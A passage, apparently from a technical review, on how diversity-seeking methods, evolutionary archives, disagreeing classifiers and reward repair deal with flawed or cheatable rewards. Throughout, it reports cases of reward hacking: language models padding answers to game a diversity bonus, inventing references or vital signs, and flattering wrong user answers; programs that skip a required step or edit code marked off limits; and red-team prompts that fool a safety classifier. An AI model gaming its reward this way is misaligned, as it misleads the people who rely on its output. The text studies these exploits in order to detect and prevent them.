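| Accuracy on seven benchmarks | 62.9% | 66.2% | 73.2% |
| Diversity, open-ended chat | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 |
| Diversity, creative prompts | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Diversity, scientific hypotheses | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.547 |
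| Diversity, ideas for new papers | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.176 |

MoDA was clearly ahead except on ideas for new papers, where DivPO produced more variety at the same quality. The accuracy figures come from the ordinary mode, without a role number, so they don't show how accurate the varied answers are. With reasoning turned on, MoDA's diversity on creative prompts rose to 0.800, compared with 0.327 for DivPO. But its quality score was only 3.39, compared with 5.06 for DivPO and 4.90 for the original model. The gate evidently let through many answers that the benchmark rated as poor.

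The request for a well-received book shows the improvement and its limits. MoDA's six modes named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but four of the others had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). I also doubt that *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, often appears on lists of top books.

### When the model games the diversity bonus

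A diversity score is also a proxy reward, and a model can exploit it. Chen and colleagues found this when they used DQO to train a model on school arithmetic with a reward that checked only the final answer. When asked how many coins a girl has in total, the model correctly answered 110, then continued with an unrelated problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The correct answer earned the reward, and the unrelated text made the response look different from the others in its group.

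They tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would get less reward. The model still exploited the term by adding text related to the prompt. In one response, after correctly adding up a man called Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a new problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. The exploit disappeared only when a learned reward model scored the whole response instead of the final answer, so the method depends on a reward model that may itself be flawed.

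*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exploit with DIVER, a method that adds a bonus for text or formulas that differ from those in other answers to the same problem. When every answer could earn the bonus, the model wrote longer and longer responses, because long responses differ more, and its accuracy collapsed. Adding a length penalty fixed the length but did not restore accuracy.

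Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus can't change which policy is best, but it doesn't seem to apply to the bonus they use, which adds up to the finished answer's diversity $d$ times a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$ and a reward of 1 for being correct, a wrong answer with $d = 1$ would earn 2, while a correct answer with $d = 0.2$ would earn 1.4.

### What gates, penalties and correct-only bonuses miss

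DIVER eventually used a gate like SMERL's, but only correct answers earn the bonus. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one at least 1, so a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one, however different it is. DIVER also caps the bonus and reduces $\lambda$ during training. This version kept responses to a reasonable length and had the best accuracy of the four tested. It seems the right default when a program can check answers reliably.

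But "correct" here means only that the final answer matches. The response about the coins would qualify for the bonus even though it includes an unrelated problem, and only the cap would limit how much the extra text could add. A faulty argument that happens to reach the right number also counts as correct, and it may receive a larger bonus than a sound argument because there are more possible faulty arguments than sound ones.

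A gate based on a learned judge fails in a similar way. Suppose a model answers medical questions, and the judge gives higher scores to answers with references but can't look the references up. Honest answers score 6, answers with invented references score 9, and the floor is 5, so both kinds pass the gate. Honest answers to a factual question tend to resemble one another, so they earn a small diversity bonus. Invented references can all be different, so the answers containing them may earn a large bonus on top of their higher score. If the judge also gives 4 to an honest answer that takes an unfamiliar approach, that answer gets no bonus, even though it is the kind of variety the bonus is meant to encourage.

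Penalties work only against tricks that somebody has noticed. Without the penalty for switching language, some MoDA models mixed languages, which made their answers seem more varied, and the quality of those answers dropped. The penalty stops this, but it would not stop models from inventing references.

Adding the diversity bonus without a gate is worse. In the MoDA experiments, a small diversity weight achieved little, and larger weights reduced accuracy in the varied modes. With no quality reward at all, accuracy in those modes collapsed. A gate is therefore worth having even with an imperfect judge, but it can't be the only check on the answers.

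### Solving problems in several attempts

Researchers usually test these methods with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time. Its pass@1 is 40%, and its pass@8 is $1 - 0.6^8$, or about 98%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 50% while pass@8 falls to 50%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe this pattern as frequent when models train on checkable rewards.

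Diversity methods often improve pass@k with little or no loss in pass@1. On school arithmetic, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 slipped from 76.8% to 76.3%. A simple entropy bonus did slightly better on both, with 92.6% and 77.0%, but it reduced quality on an instruction-following task where DQO did well. DQO's determinant may be unnecessary if only arithmetic matters.

DIVER reached a pass@32 of 50.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 6.7 points more than a method that preserves entropy. That difference is only two of the exam's 30 problems. The results on subjects outside the training data are more convincing. After training on mathematics, the best version of DIVER averaged 58.8% on three tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 56.0% for the best competing exploration method.

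Most of DMPO's reported gain on new tasks can be achieved with GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues report that training on optimisation problems with DMPO improved results on seven visual reasoning benchmarks by 2.3 points over the untrained model. GRPO gained 2.0 points with the same training data, so distribution matching added 0.3 points.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested directly whether spare solutions are useful. They took eight answers from each model, removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models trained with stored solutions were more likely to have a valid alternative.

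These are search benefits, because a reliable program checks the answers in both training and testing. The results are good evidence that varied answers help a model solve checkable problems, but much weaker evidence about imperfect rewards. A problem counts as solved under pass@k even if 31 of 32 attempts are wrong, and a user with a flawed judge may pick one of the 31. ROSA's experiment with partly wrong judges comes closer to testing the hedging benefit, but it also measured success on mathematics problems with known answers.

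## What happens when the reward can be cheated

Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, tested whether diversity helps when the reward is wrong, using two small simulated worlds where an agent can tamper with its own reward. Searching for reward alone never kept a solution that did the task as intended, while quality-diversity methods often kept one. But their success depended on the descriptor and on how easy it was to cheat. In several other experiments, a diverse search mainly produced a variety of exploits.

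### Two gridworlds with a hidden score

Both worlds are grids from a set of safety tests that DeepMind released in 2017. An agent moves one square at a time for 100 steps and collects a proxy reward. A separate safety score counts only the reward earned as intended, so an agent with a reward of 100 and a safety score of 20 got the other 80 by tampering. The algorithms never had access to the safety score.

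In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area. At each step it earns a point if the diamond is in the area and loses a point for every rock in it. Elsewhere on the grid, one square reverses the sign of the reward for rocks and another reverses it for diamonds. An agent that visits the first square can then earn extra points by pushing rocks into the goal area.

In Tomato Watering, the agent is meant to water plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many plants appear watered. On one square, every plant appears watered, so an agent that stands there gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

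Four algorithms each evolved neural networks to control the agent, in ten runs of a million evaluations. NEAT, an older evolutionary method, selects for reward and protects variety in the networks' structure, but networks with different structures can behave identically. The other three were novelty search, which ignores the reward, and two quality-diversity methods, MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition.

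Nilsen gave the last three algorithms two kinds of descriptor. In Rocks and Diamonds, the task-specific descriptor was the final position of the diamond and each rock. In Tomato Watering, it was the number of plants the agent watered and the number of different squares it visited. The generic descriptor was the full sequence of 100 actions. That is too many dimensions for the MAP-Elites grid, so that algorithm used the number of moves in each of the four directions instead.

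| Algorithm and descriptor | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering (human level is about 16) |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | no intended solution | safety score of about 5 at best |
| Novelty search, task-specific | intended solution in all ten runs | nothing near human level |
| Novelty search, generic | no intended solution | no high safety score |
| Local competition, task-specific | intended solution in all ten runs | near human level |
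| Local competition, generic | intended solution in many runs | every agent tampered |
| MAP-Elites, task-specific | intended solution in all ten runs | near human level |
| MAP-Elites, generic | intended solution in many runs | no high safety score |

### Different actions, same exploit

The generic descriptors failed in Tomato Watering because very different actions can amount to the same exploit. Suppose the bucket square has walls above it and to its right. If one agent stands there pushing against the upper wall for 90 steps and another pushes against the right-hand wall, at least 90 of their actions differ. The descriptor treats the agents as almost completely different, so both can survive as examples of diversity, although neither waters anything.

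In Rocks and Diamonds, surprisingly, a larger share of the final agents did the task as intended with the generic descriptors than with the task-specific ones. This is probably because the intended solution is easier than the exploit in that environment, since pushing one diamond takes less skill than finding the right square and then collecting rocks. In Tomato Watering, the exploit is much easier than the intended solution, because the agent only has to walk to one square and stay there instead of patrolling the plants.

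An easy exploit may also keep the search from reaching good solutions. An agent that waters a few plants clumsily could have descendants that water them well, but it gets less reward than an agent that exploits the bucket, and is eliminated if the two compete. Nilsen therefore warns that tampering can make it harder to learn the intended behaviour, even for algorithms that seek diversity.

### How much the descriptors gave away

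The task-specific descriptors already capture much of the true objective. The number of plants watered is close to that objective, so a designer could reward it directly. With this descriptor, MAP-Elites always has a place for agents that water many plants, however much more reward an agent gets under the bucket.

The descriptor for Rocks and Diamonds has a similar effect. In the cell where the diamond ends up in the goal and the rocks outside it, reversing the sign for rocks gains little, so the intended solution is likely to have the highest reward in that cell. The success of the generic descriptors is therefore better evidence for diversity itself, but they succeeded only in the world where cheating was harder.

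Even the successful runs produced many exploits. In Tomato Watering, both quality-diversity methods kept finding agents with higher rewards, and the number of tampering agents grew throughout the runs. The exploits earned more in both worlds, so a quality floor just below the best score would have removed the intended solutions.

The researchers also needed the hidden safety score to recognise the good agents, so a user without one would need another way to check the agents afterwards. Another weakness is that the comparison covers only the final populations. NEAT may have found intended solutions during the search and discarded them, so saving everything it tried would have been a useful control.

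### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for an image classifier, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The archive had one cell per class, and a picture's score was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that class. They hoped to get recognisable pictures, which was reasonable because users of the website Picbreeder had bred recognisable objects with the same kind of image generator by picking the pictures they liked.

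After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11%, similar to that for real photographs, but most of the pictures were unrecognisable. A smaller network for classifying handwritten digits gave 99.99% confidence to patterns that looked nothing like digits. The pictures were also very varied, and separate runs found different patterns for the same class. To score highly, a picture needed only some feature that distinguishes its class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

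Evolving pictures for one class at a time gave the same result, so diversity neither caused this problem nor helped with it. A classifier can label far more images "starfish" than actually look like starfish, which makes exploits much easier to find than recognisable starfish. The classifier also supplied both the score and the descriptor, so a recognisable starfish and a meaningless pattern competed for the same cell.

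A second classifier exposed many of the exploits. Only 20.7% of the pictures evolved for the GoogLeNet network got the same label from AlexNet, which has a different design. Combining classifiers in the score gave less protection. When Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of three networks as the score, the evolved pictures still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. A second scorer is probably more useful if the search never optimises against it.

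The researchers also tried to repair the classifier by retraining it with the fooling pictures as an extra class. Fifteen rounds made no difference for digits. For photographs, a single round cut the median confidence of newly evolved pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the extra class. It had learned to detect the generator's style, so using it as the score would have penalised the kind of picture they originally wanted.

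### Exploits in prompt and program search

Dharna and colleagues describe two MAP-Elites archives that filled with exploits because a learned model judged the candidates. ACES generates programming puzzles and sorts them by the skills needed to solve them. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the generating model added comments listing skills that the code didn't use. A second model, which assigned the skill labels, copied the comments, and most of the archive filled with simple, irrelevant code. The search exploited the skill labels, which served as the descriptor, so a better quality score alone would not have put the puzzles in the right cells. The developers fixed the problem by showing the labelling model only the code.

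The other system, Rainbow Teaming, looks for varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers can find its weaknesses. Originally, a second model scored the prompts by classifying the responses as safe or unsafe. The search found unusual prompts that caused this classifier to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. Rainbow Teaming switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them, and this judge was harder to fool.

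Program searches have similar problems. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for compressing a language model's working memory. Each rule decides which parts of the memory to keep, and its score depends on how well the model then performs on long-text tasks. They used OpenEvolve, with a separate MAP-Elites archive on each island. To encourage variety, they ran four searches with 9 to 12 islands each.

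Two of the four searches produced rules that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the memory, compared with 95.7 without any compression. Both rules had lost the step that discards anything, so they kept the whole memory. After the researchers restored this step, the rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with about 84.5 for the best rule from the other searches. A later search with 12 islands found a sound rule that scored about 90.7 in a test with slightly milder compression. A program with the same exploit then took over as the best, and the search did not keep the sound rule.

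The archives used nearly the same two features as RankEvolve, code length and difference from other programs. Removing one small step barely changes either feature, so a rule that has lost the step is likely to land in the same cell as the sound rule it came from and replace it. The remedy was to check how much memory each rule keeps and treat any rule that exceeds the limit as invalid, whatever its score.

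*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes another exploit, in which a program meant to spread work evenly across a model's specialised parts achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the parts zero weight. The paper also reports that exploits are more frequent and subtler when a language model may rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. Such limits need to be enforced, however. In the later memory search, the exploit changed code that comments had marked as off limits, because OpenEvolve didn't enforce the marking.

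An exploit can also spread through the population if its inflated score makes it a frequent parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search in which a separate AI agent inspects the code of every candidate that passes evaluation. Candidates it flags as exploits can't become parents.

When the flaw is known, changing the score may be enough. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) used a MAP-Elites grid and several islands to evolve programs that reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. It first scored programs by their average accuracy over all distance scales. The search gained a little accuracy at small scales but lost a lot at large ones, which made the programs useless for the intended measurements. Adding a penalty for poor accuracy at large scales effectively eliminated the exploit. In several early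 runs, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs, so a search can lose its variety even with a grid and islands.

### Diversity alongside other safeguards

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used diversity as one of several safeguards when training image generators. One of its proxy rewards measured whether pictures contained the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Ordinary training raised this reward but produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

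GARDO changes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty applies only to the most suspicious pictures, about 10% of the total, which the proxy reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. GARDO also updates the reference model during training, so that the penalty doesn't hold back real progress. Diversity enters through each picture's advantage $A_i$ (its reward minus the group's average):

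$$A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the most similar picture in the group. Like a gate, this gives a below-average picture nothing for being unusual but doesn't stop a high-scoring exploit, so the method relies on the penalty for that.

The table shows the results for the object task. Quality is the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

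| Training | Proxy reward | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary training, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without diversity weighting, GARDO recovered 1.88 points of the quality that ordinary training lost, and the weighting added another 0.66. On a second task, which rewarded legible text in pictures, the gains were 1.11 and 0.53. Diversity weighting accounts for about a quarter to a third of the total improvement. A simpler change, removing a step that exaggerates small differences in reward within a group, added only about 0.2 on each task when used alone.

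He and colleagues didn't test diversity weighting without the penalty on these tasks, so how well it prevents exploitation by itself is unknown. On the object task, penalising every picture gave better quality than GARDO but a much lower proxy reward. Longer training on the text task raised GARDO's proxy reward from 0.92 to 0.96 while quality fell from 9.75 to 9.51, which suggests that some exploitation continued.

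### When sound solutions survive

These cases differ in how easily the search finds sound solutions compared with exploits, and in whether the descriptor separates the two. A simple model shows how these factors interact. Suppose a search generates $n$ candidates, each of which is sound with probability $s$ and an exploit with probability $e$. Exploits score highest, followed by sound solutions and then everything else. If they all fall in one cell, a sound solution survives only if at least one appears and no exploit does, which has probability

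$$(1-e)^n - (1-e-s)^n.$$

If exploits have their own cell, the probability is $1-(1-s)^n$, however common they are. The table gives the results for 1,000 candidates.

| | Same cell | Separate cells |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions easier to find ($s=1\%$, $e=0.1\%$) | 37% | almost 100% |
| Exploits easier to find ($s=0.1\%$, $e=1\%$) | 0.003% | 63% |

When the descriptor doesn't separate them, a longer search eventually gives worse results. With 10,000 candidates, the 37% falls below 0.01%. The model also leaves out breeding, and breeding makes an exploit more dangerous because its offspring can spread to other cells.

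The gridworld results fit this pattern. With generic descriptors, intended solutions survived only where they were easier than tampering. Using the number of watered plants as a descriptor preserved some of the harder solutions. In the experiments with fooling images and compression rules, exploits were easy to find and the descriptors didn't separate them from sound solutions. These experiments are few and dissimilar, and nobody appears to have varied these two factors independently. But they suggest that a user who suspects an easy exploit should put more effort into the descriptor, or into correcting the reward, than into a larger archive.

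### Warning signs in an archive

Several patterns in an archive should prompt a closer look:

- A score reaches a level that should be impossible, as when a rule that supposedly discards 88% of a memory does as well as no compression.
- The best score suddenly jumps. This may be a real breakthrough, so it is worth comparing the solutions from just before and just after the jump.
- Cells fill much faster than the difficulty of the task would suggest, as they did with the mislabelled puzzles.
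- Elites in different cells share an odd feature or a recent ancestor. In one run, Nguyen and colleagues found similar patterns in the cells for three kinds of lizard.
- A scorer that the search has not optimised against gives a much lower rating. GARDO uses this kind of disagreement to choose which pictures to penalise.
- Something that the score ignores takes an extreme value, such as zero weight on 97% of a model's parts.

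Re-testing rules out lucky measurements but not exploits, and an archive can contain exploits without showing any of these signs. The fooling pictures had about the same median confidence as real photographs, but anyone who looked at them could see the problem. It is therefore worth inspecting a few elites from different parts of every archive, including some with unremarkable scores.

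## Picking from the set when better information arrives

A user who ranks a finished set by the proxy reward gets the same answer as ordinary optimisation. Trying each policy once, as SMERL does, helps only if the reward is still right. If the reward is flawed, the user needs a later check, but that check doesn't have to be perfect.

### How much an imperfect check helps

Suppose a set contains one sound solution and four exploits. A check passes the sound one with probability 0.9 and each exploit with probability 0.2, and the user picks at random among those that pass. If the sound solution passes along with $k$ exploits, the user picks it with probability $1/(k+1)$. Averaging over the number of exploits that pass gives

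$$0.9 \times \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{4}{k}\frac{0.2^k\,0.8^{4-k}}{k+1} = 0.9 \times \frac{1-0.8^5}{5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.605.$$

The user therefore gets the sound solution about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a blind pick. The user gets an exploit about 35% of the time, and nothing passes in the remaining 4%.

The same check is less useful in a larger set, because more exploits pass it by chance. The table gives the probability of picking the only sound solution in sets of three sizes. In the last column, a solution must pass two checks whose errors are independent.

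| Members | Blind pick | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 22% | 56% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.5% | 20% |

The second check adds little work, since only members that passed the first one need it. With 100 members, the user makes about 121 checks on average. The two checks have to be different, because a user who looks at the carpet again will miss a bin-tipping robot for the same reason as the first time. They might catch it by watching a video of the run.

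A person who has to read a report or watch a robot to check each member can seldom check 100. It is better to group members that would probably fail for the same reason and check one from each group. If the 100 members form ten such groups and one group is sound, a single round of checks on ten representatives finds the sound group about 40% of the time. Machines can run far more trials than people can, for example when a damaged robot searches an archive for a gait that still works.

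### Labels where the members disagree

Inspection takes even less effort if the user looks only at cases where the members disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies this idea to classifiers. In its example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, and then fail on patients who have not been treated yet. Accuracy on the labelled data is the proxy reward here, and detecting the drain is the exploit.

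Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. Every head has to fit the labelled data, but the heads should make different predictions on a second, unlabelled collection from the setting where people will use the classifier. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

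The first term is the error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that no head can differ from the others by giving every image the same label.

Minimising mutual information between heads works better than maximising their disagreement. If one head detects the drain and the other always gives the opposite answer, they disagree on every image but use the same feature. With two equally common classes, their mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as for two identical heads.

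The user chooses a head by labelling the images on which the heads disagree most and keeping the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, and on one task a single label was enough. A few labels are enough because the user is only choosing between two classifiers that are already trained. If the better head is right on 80% of the images where the two disagree, it will be right on most of a sample of 16 such images more than 99% of the time.

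In the main experiment, a classifier had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Every waterbird in the labelled photographs was on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled photographs included the other combinations. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, while an ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 36.0% with the same selection step and 34.8% without it. Selection therefore added very little when the two classifiers were similar. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as for an ordinary classifier.

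DivDis also did well on tumour images from a hospital outside the labelled data, with 90.4% accuracy against 86.7% for the best competing method. It did less well on celebrity photographs where the misleading feature only partly predicted the label, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. An older method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned its settings with extra labels for each group, but 40.6% without those labels.

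With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right on every image where they disagree, so labelling only those images cannot reveal mistakes that both heads make. A user should also label a few images at random to check for these shared mistakes.

### When the right classifier is missing

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much DivDis's performance depends on the conditions in which it is used. They assumed that the selection step always picks the better classifier, so any failure meant that neither classifier was good.

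The results depended heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis works best when the misleading feature is unrelated to the true label in those data, and so predicts it correctly half the time. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards outright disagreement, works best when the misleading feature always predicts the wrong label. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when these conditions weren't met. A user usually can't tell which condition holds, because that requires labels and knowing which feature is misleading.

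Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points, and the best choice differed between datasets. Training more heads did not help. With the second-best network on the bird photographs, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Classifiers can also disagree in far more ways than there are useful features. Benoit and colleagues proved that a set can contain almost twice as many classifiers as there are test images, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the images, and still have no member that does better than guessing.

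*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) addresses part of this problem by training classifiers to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled examples, so they aren't pushed to disagree where the competing features agree. The method also performed well at detecting measurement tampering, where a system makes the sensors indicate success without achieving it. Measurement tampering is closer to the problem of a cheated reward than classifying bird photographs is.

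### Features that every good plan shares

Planners who use modelling to generate alternatives often have too many plans to inspect, and the final choice is made through a political process. Instead of inspecting each one, they can look for *must-haves*, features that every near-optimal plan shares, and *must-avoids*, features that no near-optimal plan has.

A sample of plans can't establish that a technology is a must-have or a must-avoid. Even if 500 sampled plans all include hydrogen storage, the next one may not. But in a linear model, two more optimisations can establish this by finding the least and the most hydrogen storage that any affordable plan can have, which are the kind of bounds Trutnevyte recommends. If the least is above zero, some storage is a must-have, and if the most is zero, it is a must-avoid.

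In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) did this for the European electricity system. They minimised and maximised each of eight groups of equipment, such as onshore wind and battery storage, under eight cost margins and three emissions targets, which gave 384 plans. Another 1,584 plans covered individual countries. The first 384 took 6.5 hours each on average and the country plans took 3.5, or about 8,000 hours in total if run one after another.

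A fully renewable system could do without onshore wind at 4% above the lowest cost, without offshore wind at 7.5%, and without solar at 10%. Batteries were never essential. However, every plan within 10% of the lowest cost needed more than 500 gigawatts of wind power, onshore or offshore, plus some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines. These few rules are easier to use in a public debate than 1,968 plans.

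Each rule describes one feature, so rules that hold separately may not hold together. It is affordable to drop either onshore or offshore wind, but not both. Neumann and Brown showed that a near-optimal plan exists for any total between the minimum and the maximum, but not for every way of dividing that total among regions. They also used a single set of cost assumptions, so a must-have may become optional if prices change.

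A must-have, meaning a behaviour shared by every near-optimal solution, can be a sign that the reward is flawed. For example, if every cleaning robot with a near-optimal dirt count tips out its bin, choosing another robot from the set won't fix the problem, because they all do it.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Judgements about a few solutions can also be used to correct the reward, which can then score solutions that nobody has inspected. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a proxy reward $\tilde r$ and a *reference policy*, such as an existing set of rules. The method trains a policy on the proxy, shows a person pairs of runs, one from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, and asks which is better. It learns a correction $g$ from the answers, adds it to the proxy,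 retrains the policy and repeats.

A comparison shows that the reward is wrong but not how to fix it. If a person prefers the honest robot's run (100) to the bin-tipper's (150), the correction could add more than 50 to the first or subtract more than 50 from the second. Adding to the honest run may leave other bin-tipping runs overrated. The method therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\tilde r + g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

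where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two runs in a pair and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction for a run. The first term makes the repaired reward fit the person's preferences. The second discourages changes where the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. Where it ranked them wrongly, the third discourages changes to the preferred run, so most of the correction goes to the overrated one. Both weights shrink over the rounds in case the proxy's error is of another kind.

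Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a version of the tomato-watering world. The repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy in all four. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. A method that learned a correction but compared only the trained policy's own runs did much worse, even with many preferences. Comparing one exploit with another gives little information about good behaviour, so it helps to compare against a different policy. Even a randomly initialised reference policy was useful.

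The preferences came from the true reward plus simulated noise, and real people may judge less consistently. The theory guarantees only that, with noiseless preferences and every possible pair compared, a policy that no longer changes after retraining is at least as good as the reference. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that some exploitable error remained.

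Sometimes the new information is a correct example instead of a comparison. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends a method that keeps a list of candidate rewards and gives the answer with the most weighted votes. After each correct example, the method deletes every candidate that rates the example as bad. It doubles the weight of those that rate the example as good but the method's own answer as bad. With 1,000 candidates that rate every answer as either good or bad, the true one starts with a weight of 1/1,000, which doubles after each mistake. The total weight never rises above 1, so the method can make at most nine mistakes. Dewasurendra proves similar limits for continuous families of rewards, though the general method can be very slow. As with ROSA, the limit requires the true reward, or a close approximation, to be on the list.

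### Which outputs to label

A team that wants to correct a learned judge before training on it must decide which outputs to show the experts. Typical outputs from the current model may reveal none of the judge's mistakes that training will exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice.

Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the judge after correction, and $\rho(x)$ the probability of choosing output $x$ for labelling. As in the language-model section, training on a reward $f$ produces the model $\pi_f \propto \pi_0 e^{\beta f}$, but $\beta$ is now the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The regret is how much worse the trained model is than one trained on the true reward, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the original model. They proved that

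$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C(\rho)\;\operatorname{Var}_{x\sim\rho}\big(h(x)-r(x)\big), \qquad C(\rho) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\max_x \frac{\pi_f(x)}{\rho(x)}.$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs the experts labelled. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is large if training on some reward in the set $\mathcal F$ of possible rewards would make a model often produce an output that the experts are unlikely to label. For example, an output that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being labelled but makes up half of a trained model's answers gives a factor of 5,000.

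*Envelope sampling* makes the worst-case factor as small as possible. It takes each output's highest probability under any of the possible trained models, then rescales these values to add up to one. Suppose two possible trained models give three outputs the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The highest values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 1.7, so envelope sampling picks the outputs 47%, 47% and 6% of the time and has a coverage factor of 1.7. Labelling outputs from the first model alone would have a factor of 8, because the second model's most likely output would come up only 10% of the time.

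In practice, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie close to the original judge, though they acknowledge that a user typically can't verify this. They first train a model on the original judge, then sample from it in a way that favours its less likely outputs. This sampling can take a lot of computation. In one simulation, simple rejection sampling would need about 240,000 attempts for each output it kept. Training a special sampler avoids this problem, but they have demonstrated this only on small problems.

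The main experiment trained a small language model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a precise blood pressure when the doctor had said only that it was normal. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of a physician, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to fit the labels. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

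| Notes used to correct the judge | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Typical notes from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, although the notes were hardly better than before training. In a second experiment, a judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. Without correction, training raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1% after 256 labels, while labelling the original model's answers left it above 33%.

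Labelling random outputs from the model trained on the uncorrected judge is simpler than envelope sampling and did about as well on the clinical task. After 64 updates, it left 1 note in 192 with at least three invented vital signs, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for labelling typical notes. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling outputs that the flawed judge rewards. Envelope sampling's broader sample matters when there are several exploits of different strengths. In a simulation where the judge favoured four bad outputs by 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the trained model produced almost only the first, so labelling its outputs corrected only that error. Envelope sampling found all four. A team with a small budget could start with the simpler method and switch to envelope sampling if new exploits keep appearing after each correction.

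### When no member passes

If no member passes, the user should not take the one that came closest. In the example, all five members of a set with one sound solution and four exploits fail only 4% of the time, whereas all members of a set of five exploits fail 33% of the time. A user who was 80% confident that the set contained a sound solution should be only 33% confident after seeing all five fail.

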